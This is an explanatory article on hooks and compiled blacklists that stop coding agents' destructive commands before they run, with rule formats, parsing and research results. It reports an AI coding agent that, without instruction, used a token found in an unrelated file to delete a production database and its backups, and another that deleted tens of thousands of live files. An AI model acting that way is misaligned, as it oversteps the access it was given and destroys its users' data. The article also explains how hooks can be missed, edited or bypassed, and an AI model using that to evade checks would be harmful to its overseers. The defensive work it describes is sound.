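# Blocking destructive actions by coding agents before they run: compiled blacklists and fail-open hooks

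## Tool calls, destructive actions and the hook that runs before them

A coding agent is a large language model connected to a computer so that it can change software. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a command, edit a file or use an outside service. An ordinary program then carries out the request. Most mistaken tool calls do little harm, since a developer can rewrite a bad edit. A few, called *destructive actions*, delete or overwrite something that is hard to recover.

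One safeguard is to check each tool call against a *blacklist* (also called a denylist), which is a list of actions to refuse. Any action not on the list is allowed. A build step compiles the list into a *policy snapshot*, a fixed, versioned file. Just before a tool call runs, a small program called a *hook* compares the call with the snapshot and returns a *verdict*: allow, deny, or ask a person. If the hook crashes, times out or returns something unreadable, the call runs anyway. Such a hook *fails open*, whereas one that *fails closed* would hold the call. Several coding tools support this general pattern.

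### One tool call, from request to result

The *runner* is the program that runs the agent's loop and executes its tool calls. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are runners. Many researchers prefer the word *harness*. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, uses it for the software layer that surrounds a model with tools, memory, permission boundaries and an execution loop. In the survey's account of how models use code to reason, the model proposes procedures and the harness executes them. Likewise, a coding agent's model proposes commands and the runner executes them.

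OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a loop in which the model either writes a final answer for the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the runner executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model replies with a message and no further request. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle, in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats.

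The hook runs after the model requests a tool call and before the call executes. Anthropic's reference manual for Claude Code hooks gives an example in which the model requests the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation. Before running the command, Claude Code raises an event named PreToolUse and applies two filters, one for the tool (here Bash, a command shell) and one for the kind of command (here `rm`, which removes files). Both match, so Claude Code starts the hook, a short script, and passes it the tool call as structured text. The script finds `rm -rf` in the command and prints a decision to deny. Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason.

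A request to run the project's tests would not match the second filter, so the script would never start. A request to remove one named file would start the script, which would find nothing to block and return no decision. Claude Code would then apply its normal permission rules to the call, because returning no decision does not approve it.

The model takes no part between requesting a tool call and receiving the result. The runner calls the hook, so the model cannot skip it, and the script checks the command regardless of the model's reasons for requesting it. A rule in the prompt, by contrast, is more text for the model to take into account, and whether it has any effect depends on what the model generates next. The hook works only if the runner calls it, passes it the whole request and follows its decision. It also inspects only the tool call, so once the runner has started a program,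 the hook does not track what that program does.

### What makes an action destructive

Whether an action is destructive depends partly on whether anyone can reverse it, and how much work that would take. The command's name is a poor guide to this, because a command that deletes a few minutes' worth of compiler output may differ only in its path from one that deletes the only copy of a dataset. The folder in Anthropic's example has the name of a temporary build folder. If it held only build output, the denial was a *false block*, which is the hook's denial of a harmless tool call. The opposite error is a *miss*, a destructive tool call that a working hook allows.

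In version control, too, the damage depends on circumstances. Git, the usual system for recording a project's history, allows a forced push, which replaces the history on a shared server with the sender's version, and a hard reset, which discards edits that the developer has not yet saved to the history. A colleague's copy will often repair the damage from a forced push, but the edits discarded by a hard reset may exist nowhere else. In a database, dropping a table removes its rows and structure, and a delete statement without a condition removes all the rows. An operator can usually roll back either change until the database commits it; afterwards, recovery generally means restoring a backup. Whether a deleted cloud resource, such as a storage volume (a virtual disk) or a whole project, can be recovered depends largely on whether the provider deletes it at once or after a delay.

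The definition also covers scope, meaning how much the action affects. Scope often determines whether recovery is possible. An action that deletes both the data and its backup can end a business, while one that leaves the backup intact is a nuisance.

### Two deletions in 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database, which held its customers' live data. The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, on a routine task in staging, a test version of the system. It ran into a credential mismatch and, without being told to, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. This required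 an API token, a string that authorises requests to a service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and had not known that it also allowed volumes to be deleted.

The deletion took a single request and nine seconds. By Crane's account, it also removed the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume, and left him with a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived at rental counters where staff had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

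When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted one of its written rules, "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" without an explicit request, and wrote that it had violated every principle in its instructions. This statement, which headlines called a confession, is weak evidence about why the agent deleted the volume. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* pointed out that a model generates such a statement from patterns in its training data and from the conversation. The quoted rule was also about Git commands, and the agent had deleted the volume through a web API. Still, Crane was right to conclude that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", because the text of a rule could not have stopped the request once the agent had issued it.

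Railway confirmed the core of the story. In a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that an agent had used a token from the user's machine to delete a production volume, and that Railway's API had treated the request like any other authenticated one. He also wrote that customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through the API was immediate and final. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

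The accounts conflict on other points. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full authority. Abdelwahab listed several narrower kinds and wrote that this token had the broadest scope available, though he conceded that Railway's token creation process had not made the choice obvious. Crane believed the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made them look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. Crane posted on 27 April that the data had been restored. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete and noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement. The sequence of events inside the agent's session therefore rests on Crane's account and on what the agent wrote afterwards. *Incident 1469*, the case's entry in the public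 AI Incident Database, uses the word "reportedly". Blame was also disputed. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that many users on X thought PocketOS's own choices might have mattered as much as anything Cursor or Railway did.

Crane wanted the services that agents call to require confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself and to issue tokens with narrower powers. Railway's delay is also built into the service, so it protects the volume from every caller, human or machine. A hook protects only against calls that pass through the runner where it is installed, and it could have refused this request only if its blacklist covered the deletion and the hook could recognise it. But a developer can add a hook without waiting for each provider to change its API.

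The second case is less well documented, because every detail comes from one Reddit post that has since disappeared. In TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, published on 25 September 2026, a developer alleged that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains how this reportedly happened. The developer had asked for a series of repairs to software that analyses stock-options data, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went smoothly. The eleventh rebuilt a test environment containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but here pointed to the live working files. The cleanup followed the junctions and deleted those files. It also destroyed the contents and history stored in the Git repository, so Git could still list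 thousands of file names but could no longer restore the files.

If the account is accurate, deletion was a legitimate part of the job, but the cleanup removed roughly 55,550 files when it was supposed to remove only about 7,300 of them. A blanket ban on deleting would have stopped the wanted work too. The developer also had the problem that Crane thought he had, because the same deletion could have reached the copy meant for recovery.

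### Other ways to restrain an agent

A blacklist lets ordinary work proceed and blocks only the actions its writer thought to include. An allowlist blocks every action that is not on it, including dangerous ones nobody foresaw, but coding agents run such a variety of commands that a strict allowlist also interrupts much harmless work.

A permission prompt pauses the agent until a person approves or rejects the action. That person may know things about the project that no list contains. The protection depends on how carefully they review each request, and nobody is there to respond when an agent works overnight.

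A sandbox confines the agent to an environment with limited access to the rest of the machine or network, so a bad deletion affects only what is inside. It does not evaluate the agent's actions, and it does little to protect a remote database if the sandbox contains a working credential and a connection to it.

These controls are easy to combine. In Claude Code, as the example above shows, if the hook returns no decision on a call, the call must still pass the runner's permission rules.

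### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for checks of this kind since 1972, when James P. Anderson described the *reference monitor* in a report for the United States Air Force. A reference monitor is a component that allows or refuses programs' access to files and devices. The system must invoke it on every access, the programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

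Claude Code's hooks meet the first requirement fairly well. Anthropic states that the PreToolUse event fires on every tool call in the loop except one that ends the conversation, and that it also fires for subagents, which are helper agents started by a main agent. But an event can fire without any hook running, because the person who configures the hook chooses which tools it applies to, and a filter with a slightly wrong tool name matches nothing. Failing open departs further from the requirement, because calls run unchecked whenever the hook breaks. The designer deliberately accepts this so that a faulty hook does not stop all work.

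How easily a hook can be tampered with depends on where it is. In Anthropic's example, the script is in the project folder, where a coding agent may well have permission to edit it. An administrator can instead install hooks through managed settings, which an organisation controls centrally. User and project settings cannot switch off hooks installed this way.

The third requirement favours the simplest version of the design, a short program that compares a request with a fixed file, because people can read and test it. Claude Code also accepts hooks that let a language model make the decision, but no one knows how to verify a large model in Anderson's sense. Even for the simple version, Anthropic describes the filter on shell commands as "best-effort" and advises developers to enforce a hard denial through the permission system. A blacklist hook is best thought of as a partial reference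 monitor, with gaps that its designers know about and in some cases chose.

In working order, the mechanism runs as follows:

1. A person writes the blacklist.
2. A compiler checks the blacklist and turns it into a policy snapshot.
3. The model requests a tool call, and the runner passes the request to the hook before executing anything.
4. The hook reads the snapshot and compares the call with it. It has to finish within the *latency budget*, the longest time that it may add to a tool call.
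5. The hook returns its verdict to the runner.
6. The runner acts on the verdict: it executes the call, puts the question to a person, or refuses the call and tells the model why.
7. If no readable verdict arrives in time, the fail-open rule applies and the runner lets the call go ahead.

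## Writing the blacklist and compiling it into a snapshot

People write and review the blacklist, so its source should be easy to read. A compiler then translates the source into a snapshot that the hook can search quickly. The example rule below, which doesn't come from any particular tool, blocks `git reset --hard`.

```yaml
id: git.reset-hard
tool: shell
pattern: '^git\s+reset\s+--hard\b'
scope: all repositories
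exceptions:
  - repository: '^scratch-'
verdict: deny
reason: >-
  git reset --hard discards uncommitted edits.
  Run git stash first, or ask the developer.
tests:
  deny:
    - git reset --hard
    - git reset --hard HEAD~1
  allow:
    - git reset --soft HEAD~1
    - git commit -m "Explain git reset --hard"
    - {repository: scratch-demo, command: git reset --hard}
```

### The fields of a rule

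Logs, exceptions and error messages refer to the rule by its identifier, which should stay the same when the author improves the pattern. The tool field limits the rule to shell commands. The pattern is a regular expression, a notation for describing text. Here, `^` marks the start of the command, `\s+` stands for one or more spaces, and `\b` marks the end of a word.

The rule's scope is every repository (a project's files together with their Git history), with an exception for those whose names begin with `scratch-`, which the imagined team uses for throwaway copies. The verdict is deny. The model reads the reason before choosing its next step, so a useful reason includes a safer alternative. The tests are commands for which the author already knows the correct verdict.

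Real formats leave out some of these fields and add others. OpenAI's *Rules* describes the format for Codex, which OpenAI labels experimental. These rules control which commands Codex may run outside its sandbox. Codex applies them itself, in a layer separate from its hooks, as Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, found when they studied the source code of eleven runners. In Codex's format the illustrative rule would look like this:

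```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "reset", "--hard"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "Discards uncommitted edits. Use `git stash` first.",
    match = ["git reset --hard HEAD~1"],
    not_match = ["git reset --soft HEAD~1"],
)
```

The pattern is a list of words that must match the beginning of the command exactly, though any position can hold several alternatives. If the decision is `forbidden`, Codex refuses the command. If it is `prompt`, Codex asks a person, and if it is `allow`, Codex runs the command outside the sandbox without asking. The decision defaults to `allow`, so a rule meant to block a command will permit it if the author forgets to set the decision. The format has no field for scope, which depends on where the rule's file is. Codex loads the rules inside a project folder only if the user has marked the project's configuration as trusted.

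Endor Labs, a software security company that sells hooks for several coding agents, puts the scope in the rule itself. An author can list the repositories and users that a rule covers and the users it exempts. An exemption must match the whole user name, so a short pattern doesn't exempt other users by accident. Scoping works only if the runner supplies the repository and user. Claude Code sessions don't pass a repository to Endor Labs' hook, so limiting a rule to certain repositories has no effect there yet. The exception for scratch repositories in the illustration would have the same problem.

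### Choosing the rules

A blacklist's author would naturally start with known incidents. The PocketOS deletion, for example, showed the need for a rule against deleting volumes through Railway's API. Jeffrey Emanuel and Darin Gordon's *destructive_command_guard*, an open-source hook, has a group of rules for Railway's API and command-line tool. Such a rule has to be broad enough to catch variants of the request PocketOS's agent sent, but narrow enough to allow ordinary deployments to Railway.

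The reported deletion through Windows junctions is harder to write a rule for, because some of the deletion was wanted. A pattern can't separate the folders the agent should delete from those it should keep if the command looks the same for both. Endor Labs' session limits are a partial solution. A rule's author can let the first 20 matching commands in a session run and block the rest. But the hook counts calls, not files, so one cleanup command that removed tens of thousands of files would count as only one of the 20.

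A blacklist based only on past incidents also misses destructive commands that haven't caused one yet. Its author can fill some of these gaps by reading the manual for each tool the agents use and picking out the commands that delete or overwrite data.

Most authors then group the rules by domain, such as Git, the file system, databases and cloud services. A database administrator can review the database rules without reading the rest, and a team that runs no databases can leave that group off and avoid its false blocks. Endor Labs supplies more than 50 ready-made policies and enables almost all of them by default.

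It is also useful to divide the list by severity. Barbaste and colleagues found this division in Hermes, a runner from Nous Research. Twelve patterns, for actions such as formatting a disk or deleting the whole file system, stay in force even when the user has switched off approvals. Another 47 patterns cover commands that are dangerous but sometimes justified. The split makes exceptions easier to manage, because nobody has a good reason to exempt an agent from the first twelve.

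### Compiling the rules

The compiler first checks that each rule has the required fields, uses a recognised tool and verdict, and doesn't share an identifier with another rule by mistake. A misspelt tool name should cause an error, not a warning, because the rule would look fine but never match anything.

Next, the compiler resolves exceptions and precedence. Rules often come from several layers, such as the company, the team and the project, and two of them may cover the same command. Codex applies the most restrictive decision, so `forbidden` overrides `prompt`, and `prompt` overrides `allow`. An extra rule can therefore never loosen a prohibition, which protects central rules from local changes. In Endor Labs, when policies share a name, the one saved closest to the team's own part of the organisation replaces the others. This makes exceptions easy to grant, because a team can loosen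 a company policy by saving a milder version under the same name.

If the company denies hard resets and a project file requires a person's approval instead, a compiler using Codex's order would keep the denial. The snapshot has to include the exception for scratch repositories as a condition, because the repository an agent will be working in isn't known at compile time.

The compiler then checks that each regular expression is well formed and, if the snapshot format allows, translates it into instructions that the hook can run directly. This is also a good time to reject expressions that could take very long to run on an unusual command. A snapshot that stores the patterns as plain text is easier to inspect, but the hook has to translate them when it starts.

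A keyword index saves the hook from trying every pattern on every command. Any command that matches the example rule must contain the word `reset`, so the compiler files the rule under that word, and the hook skips the rule for commands without it. The keyword must occur in every command the pattern can match, or the hook will miss some of the commands the rule was supposed to catch.

Once the full set of rules is assembled, the compiler should run the tests against all of them together, because one rule may block a command that another allows. If the hard-reset rule lacked the `^`, for example, it would match the commit message that only mentions the command, and the fourth test would fail. Adding `^` fixes this, provided that the hook splits a compound command into its parts before comparing them with the rules.

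Codex does this testing each time it loads the rules. The `match` field holds commands that the rule should cover, and `not_match` holds commands that it should not. The README for *codex-execpolicy*, the part of Codex that evaluates the rules, compares these examples to unit tests. They test only the commands that the rule's author thought of. OpenAI also provides `codex execpolicy check`, which prints the strictest decision for a given command and lists the rules that matched. The rule files are written in Starlark, a language with Python-like syntax. Codex can run them without side effects such as changes to files, so loading a policy cannot do damage.

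If every test passes, the compiler writes the snapshot. In the illustration, the file begins with a header, followed by one record for each rule:

```json
{"format": 1, "version": "2026-10-07.1", "sha256": "5b1e..."}
{"id": "git.reset-hard", "tool": "shell", "keyword": "reset", "regex": "^git\\s+reset\\s+--hard\\b", "skip_repositories": "^scratch-", "verdict": "deny", "reason": "git reset --hard discards uncommitted edits. Run git stash first, or ask the developer."}
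```

The compiler removes the tests, because the hook does not need them. It turns the exception into a condition named `skip_repositories` and doubles the backslashes, as JSON requires. The header contains a version and a hash, a short fingerprint that the compiler calculates from the records. If a single character of a record changes, the hash no longer matches, so the hook can detect a damaged or half-written file. It cannot detect deliberate tampering, since anyone able to rewrite the records could also calculate a new hash. To detect tampering, the organisation needs a digital signature or a copy of the hash stored where the agent cannot reach it.

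### Keeping the snapshot current

The simplest reason to use a snapshot is speed. If the runner starts the hook afresh for each call, the hook loses everything it held in memory when it exits. Without a snapshot, it would have to merge and test the whole blacklist again on every call, hundreds of times a day.

A snapshot also makes decisions consistent, because two machines with the same snapshot and the same version of the hook will reach the same verdict on the same request. Codex instead reads the rule files themselves at startup. When a developer adds a command to the allow list in the terminal, Codex writes a new rule to that developer's own file so that it doesn't have to ask again. As a result, two colleagues who began with the same rules may have different ones a month later.

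If the hook logs the snapshot's version with each verdict, someone investigating an incident can look up which rules applied. When a new rule blocks harmless work, an administrator can roll back by restoring the previous snapshot. The rule's author still has to correct the source, or the next build will bring the fault back.

The main drawback of snapshots is that they go stale. Endor Labs' client downloads a snapshot when an agent session starts and saves it as a local file with one policy on each line. The hook checks every event in that session against this file, and for pattern rules it needs no network connection. A new or edited policy therefore reaches a developer's machine only when the next session starts, so Endor Labs recommends telling developers to restart their agents. If a session runs from Friday through the weekend, the agent keeps Friday's rules even if someone fixes a dangerous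 gap on Saturday. More frequent updates would shorten the delay, but the rules could then change in the middle of a task.

Old hooks can also misread new snapshots, with results that are hard to predict. Versions of Endor Labs' client that predate session limits ignore the limit and apply the policy's action to every matching call, which is stricter than the author intended. Versions that predate the option of referring a command to a language model do not recognise that action, so they let the command run. The `format` number in the illustrative header lets a hook reject a snapshot in a format it does not support and keep using the previous one.

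The hook may read the snapshot while the installer is replacing it, so the installer should write the new snapshot under a temporary name, check it, and then rename it over the old file. The operating system can make this rename *atomic*, which means the hook finds either the whole old file or the whole new one.

If a new snapshot fails to compile, the installer should leave the last valid one in place. Endor Labs' hook similarly keeps the last snapshot it fetched when a download fails. A fail-open design needs this fallback because a hook without a readable snapshot would let every call through. The installer should also report the failure to someone, since otherwise the machine can run for months on old rules that everyone believes have changed.

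### Rules that depend on earlier events

The illustrative rule judges each command by itself. But whether a hard reset does any harm depends on what happened before it, and in particular on whether the project contains unsaved edits. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a system called FORGE whose rules can take such history into account. They write the rules in Datalog, a language that came out of database research and consists of if-then statements. An illustrative version of the hard-reset rule might read:

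```
Deny(a) :- HardReset(a), not StashedSinceLastEdit(a).
```

This rule denies action `a` if it is a hard reset and there is no record of the agent setting its edits aside since it last changed a file. Other rules would define both conditions in terms of recorded events.

As the agent works, FORGE records its messages, tool calls and results in a graph and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, an agent reads an outside document containing hidden instructions, reads a secret file, and then tries to email someone outside the organisation. Each action may be legitimate by itself, but their rule denies the email because its history includes both untrusted text and secret data, however many steps lie in between. In another case study, they used FORGE to require a security scan before a coding agent in the VS Code editor could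 push its changes.

In FORGE, a denial overrides a permission, and if no rule produces either, the operator's chosen default applies. Datalog guarantees that evaluation finishes and gives a single answer for any finite set of facts. An author can also check for contradictory or redundant rules before using them, although these checks may miss problems in recursive rules.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in material an agent reads. Adding FORGE's rules cut the share of successful attacks to 0.9%, from 14.1% with a defence that relied on prompting alone. The share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. That would be a large loss for a coding team, although these rules target data leaks, and a narrower set aimed at deletions might interfere less with ordinary work.

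FORGE's guarantee holds only if the system intercepts every relevant action and records events faithfully. In the hard-reset example, if the developer has also been typing in an editor that FORGE does not observe, the graph lacks those edits and the rule may allow a reset that destroys them. Because verdicts also depend on past events, two machines with identical rules can give different verdicts on the same command, so an investigator needs the record of events as well as the snapshot's version number.

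### Compiling a written policy and replaying old runs

Many organisations already have their rules in ordinary prose, which a language model can translate into rules a program can check. FORGE offers this option, and Palumbo and colleagues then check that the translated rules cover every requirement and that each one has a basis in the text. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often such translations go wrong for customer-service agents. Their figures do not carry over directly to coding, but a blacklist for coding agents could contain the same kinds of error.

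A NOMOS rule has an identifier, a type, a list of tools, a condition and the policy sentence it came from. The type is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while its condition is true, or a precondition, which blocks a call until its condition becomes true. When information is missing, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition stops it. A blacklist consists of prohibitions, so a hook that lacks information tends to miss calls it should block.

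The NOMOS compiler divides the policy into clauses and asks a language model five times to turn each clause into candidate rules. The model has to choose the rules' conditions from a fixed list that people prepare for each domain. Ordinary code then checks each candidate against the descriptions of the available tools, and the compiler keeps the candidates that a majority of the attempts produced. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates (37%) for an airline policy and 7 of 53 (13%) for a retail policy.

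One of the retail defects would have stopped all work. The policy required the agent to authenticate the customer first, and the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until then, including the two that perform the authentication. A rule in a coding blacklist could similarly block the backup command that its own message recommends. NOMOS repeats most of its checks when it loads a rule file, and this caught a rule, produced by a more capable model, that would have refused every call in the airline domain. However, the checks examine each rule separately, so they can miss two rules that each block the action needed to satisfy the other.

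With the compiled rules enforced, the share of data-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tests and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tests. Yu and colleagues scored these violations against their own encoding of the policy. The number of data-changing calls in the airline tests also fell, from 353 to 116.

To find rules that were well formed but wrong, Yu and colleagues replayed the rules over recordings of an agent that had worked without them. For each combination of rule and tool, they counted how many calls in successful runs the rule would have refused. One telecom policy that they used during development required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler instead banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they should be sent. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests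 in successful runs. The same condition also applied to a tool that reactivates a customer's phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The right fix was to remove the rule from payment requests and keep it for phone lines.

This test is easy to run because the recordings already exist and replaying them doesn't require a language model, but it is coarse. Yu and colleagues flag a combination only if it refuses at least 90% of the calls. They chose that threshold partly because the telecom rule had let two calls through, so the telecom example isn't independent proof that the threshold is right. No combination in the airline or retail rules reached 90%, though one refused 83.3% of the calls to a tool that was called only six times. A blacklist rule that refused half of all folder deletions in successful coding sessions would be a serious nuisance, yet it would not be flagged.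 A coding team would do better to review every rule that fires in a successful session.

The replay has limits too. A run can succeed even though it includes a call the hook should have refused. When the hook would have refused a call, the recording continues unchanged, whereas a live agent would have tried something else. Successful runs are also of little use for finding destructive calls that the rules miss, because few of them contain any.

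## How the hook decides on one tool call

For each tool call, the hook finds the rules that could apply and tests them. The pseudocode below is illustrative and matches the snapshot with the hard-reset rule.

```text
decide(call, snapshot):
    text = the command, or the file path if the call edits a file
    for each part of text:                    # "a && b" has two parts
        part = normalise(part)                # /usr/bin/git becomes git
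        for each rule for this tool:
            if rule.keyword is not in part:       skip this rule
            if an exception to the rule applies:  skip this rule
            if rule.regex matches part:           return deny, rule.reason
    return allow
```

Here "allow" means only that no rule matched, so the runner's own permission rules still apply.

### Why the steps come in this order

*destructive_command_guard* (dcg) takes almost the same steps. Its built-in rules are part of the program rather than a separate snapshot, and a team can add its own rules in YAML files.

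The hook first reads the request, which arrives as JSON, and extracts the command. The request often contains other text, such as the agent's description of the command's purpose. If the hook searched that text too, it could deny a harmless command whose description mentioned a hard reset. dcg immediately allows any call to a tool other than a shell, since its patterns describe only shell commands. A hook that also guarded file edits would extract the file path at this step.

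Next, dcg normalises the command, because the same command can be written in several ways. A pattern that begins with `^git` doesn't match `/usr/bin/git reset --hard`, so dcg strips the folder from the program's name. It leaves the arguments alone, because in `git add /usr/bin/something` the path specifies what to add. The patterns handle other variations. For example, they match the flags that make `rm` delete folders without confirmation whether the flags are together or apart, in either order, and in short or long form.

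The hook checks a command for keywords before matching it against patterns because the keyword check is faster. In dcg, each group of rules has its own keywords. The hook first looks for a keyword from any active group, then checks for each group's keywords separately. dcg's developers say that more than 99% of non-destructive commands skip the patterns this way. That share must depend on what the agent does, since `git` is a keyword and every `git status` goes on to the next step.

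Normalisation must come before the keyword test if it can reveal new words, for instance by decoding text. In dcg, normalisation only shortens the program's name, so the order does not matter. The documentation gives one order in its description of the pipeline and the other in a sample trace.

dcg checks exceptions before the blacklist because safe and destructive commands can look alike. `git checkout -b feature` creates a branch, while `git checkout -- file.txt` discards the edits to a file. dcg tries 34 safe patterns and allows the command if one matches. If none matches, it tries its 16 core destructive patterns. One safe pattern covers recursive deletion inside `/tmp`, so dcg would allow the `rm -rf /tmp/build` call that the hook in Anthropic's example denied.

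This order makes a careless exception dangerous, because the exception overrides a correct rule. `git restore --staged` takes a file out of the next commit without changing the file's contents, so it needs an exception. Adding `--worktree` makes the same command discard edits, so the exception must not cover that form, which dcg blocks. In a longer command line, an exception should clear only the part it matches.

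Some exceptions depend on the state of the project. Agents often got stuck when a Git rebase, which replays a developer's commits on top of newer ones, failed halfway. The usual fix is to discard some edits, but dcg used to block that. It now checks whether a rebase is in progress and, if so, relaxes four of its rules but still blocks hard resets.

If a tool call matches nothing on the blacklist, the hook allows it. The dcg documentation describes a "zero false negatives philosophy", which means blocking too much is preferable to letting a dangerous command through. Because the hook allows calls by default, it can achieve this only for commands already on the list.

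A developer who disagrees with a verdict can get an explanation from dcg without running the command. For `git reset --hard HEAD`, the trace shows that the command contained the keyword `git`, that normalisation changed nothing, that no safe pattern matched, and that the destructive pattern `reset-hard` matched.

### Three calls against the hard-reset rule

Suppose an agent working in an ordinary repository requests these three commands, which are illustrations:

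- **Plain reset:** `git reset --hard HEAD~1`
- **Chained reset:** `git status && git reset --hard HEAD~1`
- **Search:** `grep "git reset --hard" docs/guide.md`

The plain reset discards unsaved edits, and the chained reset does the same after showing the project's state. The search only looks for the words in a file. All three contain the keyword `reset`, and the exception for scratch repositories applies to none of them, so the verdict depends on the pattern `^git\s+reset\s+--hard\b` and on the text that the hook compares with it.

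| Command | Whole line, pattern with `^` | Whole line, pattern without `^` | Each parsed command, pattern with `^` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reset | deny | deny | deny |
| Chained reset | allow (a miss) | deny | deny |
| Search | allow | deny (a false block) | allow |

With `^`, the pattern misses the chained reset because that line begins with `git status`. Without `^`, it matches the chained reset but also wrongly matches the search.

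The hook therefore has to split the line into commands first. It needs at least a simple parser that follows the shell's quoting rules, because an `&&` inside quotation marks is ordinary text and doesn't separate commands. The hook can then test `git status` and `git reset --hard HEAD~1` separately, and recognize the phrase in the search as an argument to `grep`.

An allowlist also needs the command line split into segments. The checker described in safe-chains' *Security* splits it at the shell's operators and approves the line only if it recognises every segment as safe. Otherwise, it leaves the decision to a person. A blacklist hook instead denies the line if any segment matches.

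Whether quoted text is harmless depends on the program that receives it. `grep "git reset --hard"` searches for the phrase, while `bash -c "git reset --hard"` starts a second shell that runs it as a command. dcg therefore labels each part of a command line by its role, such as executed command, inline code, data or comment. It ignores comments and plain data, and extracts inline code. If the code is for a shell, dcg checks the commands inside like any others. If it is in Python or one of several other languages, dcg parses it with that language's grammar and looks for calls that delete files.

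CC Safety Net, another hook for coding agents, also relies on parsing. Its documentation contrasts its "semantic command analysis" with the wildcard patterns in Claude Code's own permission rules. According to the project's README, *Claude Code Safety Net*, the hook unwraps shells inside shells up to ten levels deep and inspects short programs passed to Python, Node, Ruby or Perl. It too allows `git checkout -b` and blocks `git checkout --`. These are the developers' descriptions, not test results. The developers rate CC Safety Net below a sandbox for resistance to bypass because it analyses only the text of commands.

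Parsing makes the hook more complex. A reviewer can read a list of regular expressions in an afternoon, but a shell parser is a large program with its own bugs. For a rule as distinctive as the one against hard resets, a light parser that separates commands and handles quoting provides most of the benefit of a full parser.

### Weighing several kinds of evidence

In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a checker that combines parsing with several other kinds of analysis. The checker examines one shell command at a time, without access to the user's request or the conversation.

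The hook first puts the command into a standard form, a step called *canonicalisation*. CARE unwraps commands inside other shells, tidies quotation marks and decodes some encoded text, all without executing anything. It keeps the original command alongside the new form so that later steps can check both.

CARE then scores four kinds of evidence by fixed rules. The first score reflects what the command does, judged from a hand-made dictionary of command names and options. Another reflects where the command acts: reading a system file scores low, whereas writing to one that runs at every login scores high. A third comes from 139 patterns, most of them based on public catalogues of attack techniques. The last comes from the command's structure, such as deep nesting or text that doesn't parse. CARE adds them up with these weights:

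score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

The hook allows a call that scores below 0.15, denies one that scores 0.35 or more, and warns about anything in between. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a command tried to leave behind a program that would run when the shell closed. It scored 0.60 for meaning and zero on everything else, for a total of 0.18, which triggers a warning. No pattern had matched, so a hook with only those patterns would have allowed the command.

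CARE automatically turns some warnings into denials, for instance when the command writes to a protected path. It *escalates* the others to a language model, along with the evidence and an instruction to deny uncertain cases. In the example, the model denied the command. In the main test, CARE escalated only 23 of 549 commands.

Of those 549 commands, 220 were dangerous and 329 were safe. Most of the dangerous commands came from Atomic Red Team, a library of simulated attacks, and RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky code. Nearly all the safe ones came from NL2Bash, a collection of shell commands paired with English descriptions. Liu and colleagues tuned CARE's settings on a separate set of 1,313 commands and kept variants of the same command out of the test. The table shows some of their results. *Recall* is the share of dangerous commands the checker denied, and the *false-positive rate*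 is the share of safe commands it denied.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17.27% | 0.00% |
| Language model judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier | 82.27% | 45.90% |
| CARE without escalation | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| CARE with escalation | 75.91% | 0.91% |

CARE's percentages mean that it denied 167 of the 220 dangerous commands and 3 of the 329 safe ones. Its *precision*, the share of denials that were correct, was therefore 98.2% (167 of 170). The headline result is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which was 85.64%. CARE let through the other 53 dangerous commands, almost a quarter of the total, which is not apparent from the F1 score alone.

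The regular expressions are the closest method in the table to a plain blacklist. They blocked no harmless commands and missed five in six dangerous ones. That is poor for a general security filter, but 22 patterns can't cover a library of attacks, many of which steal data or open access to a machine instead of deleting anything. The result is weak evidence of how well a longer list, written for destructive actions, would catch an agent's mistakes. On another test, made of published exploit scripts, the regular expressions beat CARE with an F1 of 81.52% against 66.33%, because the scripts contained stock phrases that simple patterns match.

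Liu and colleagues also tested CARE without escalation, removing different parts. Recall fell from 75.91% to 42.27% without the dictionary of meanings, to 52.73% without path analysis, and to 73.18% without structural analysis. In this test, information about what a command does and where it acts mattered far more than the extra structural clues, although the parser still helped to separate the parts of a complicated command line.

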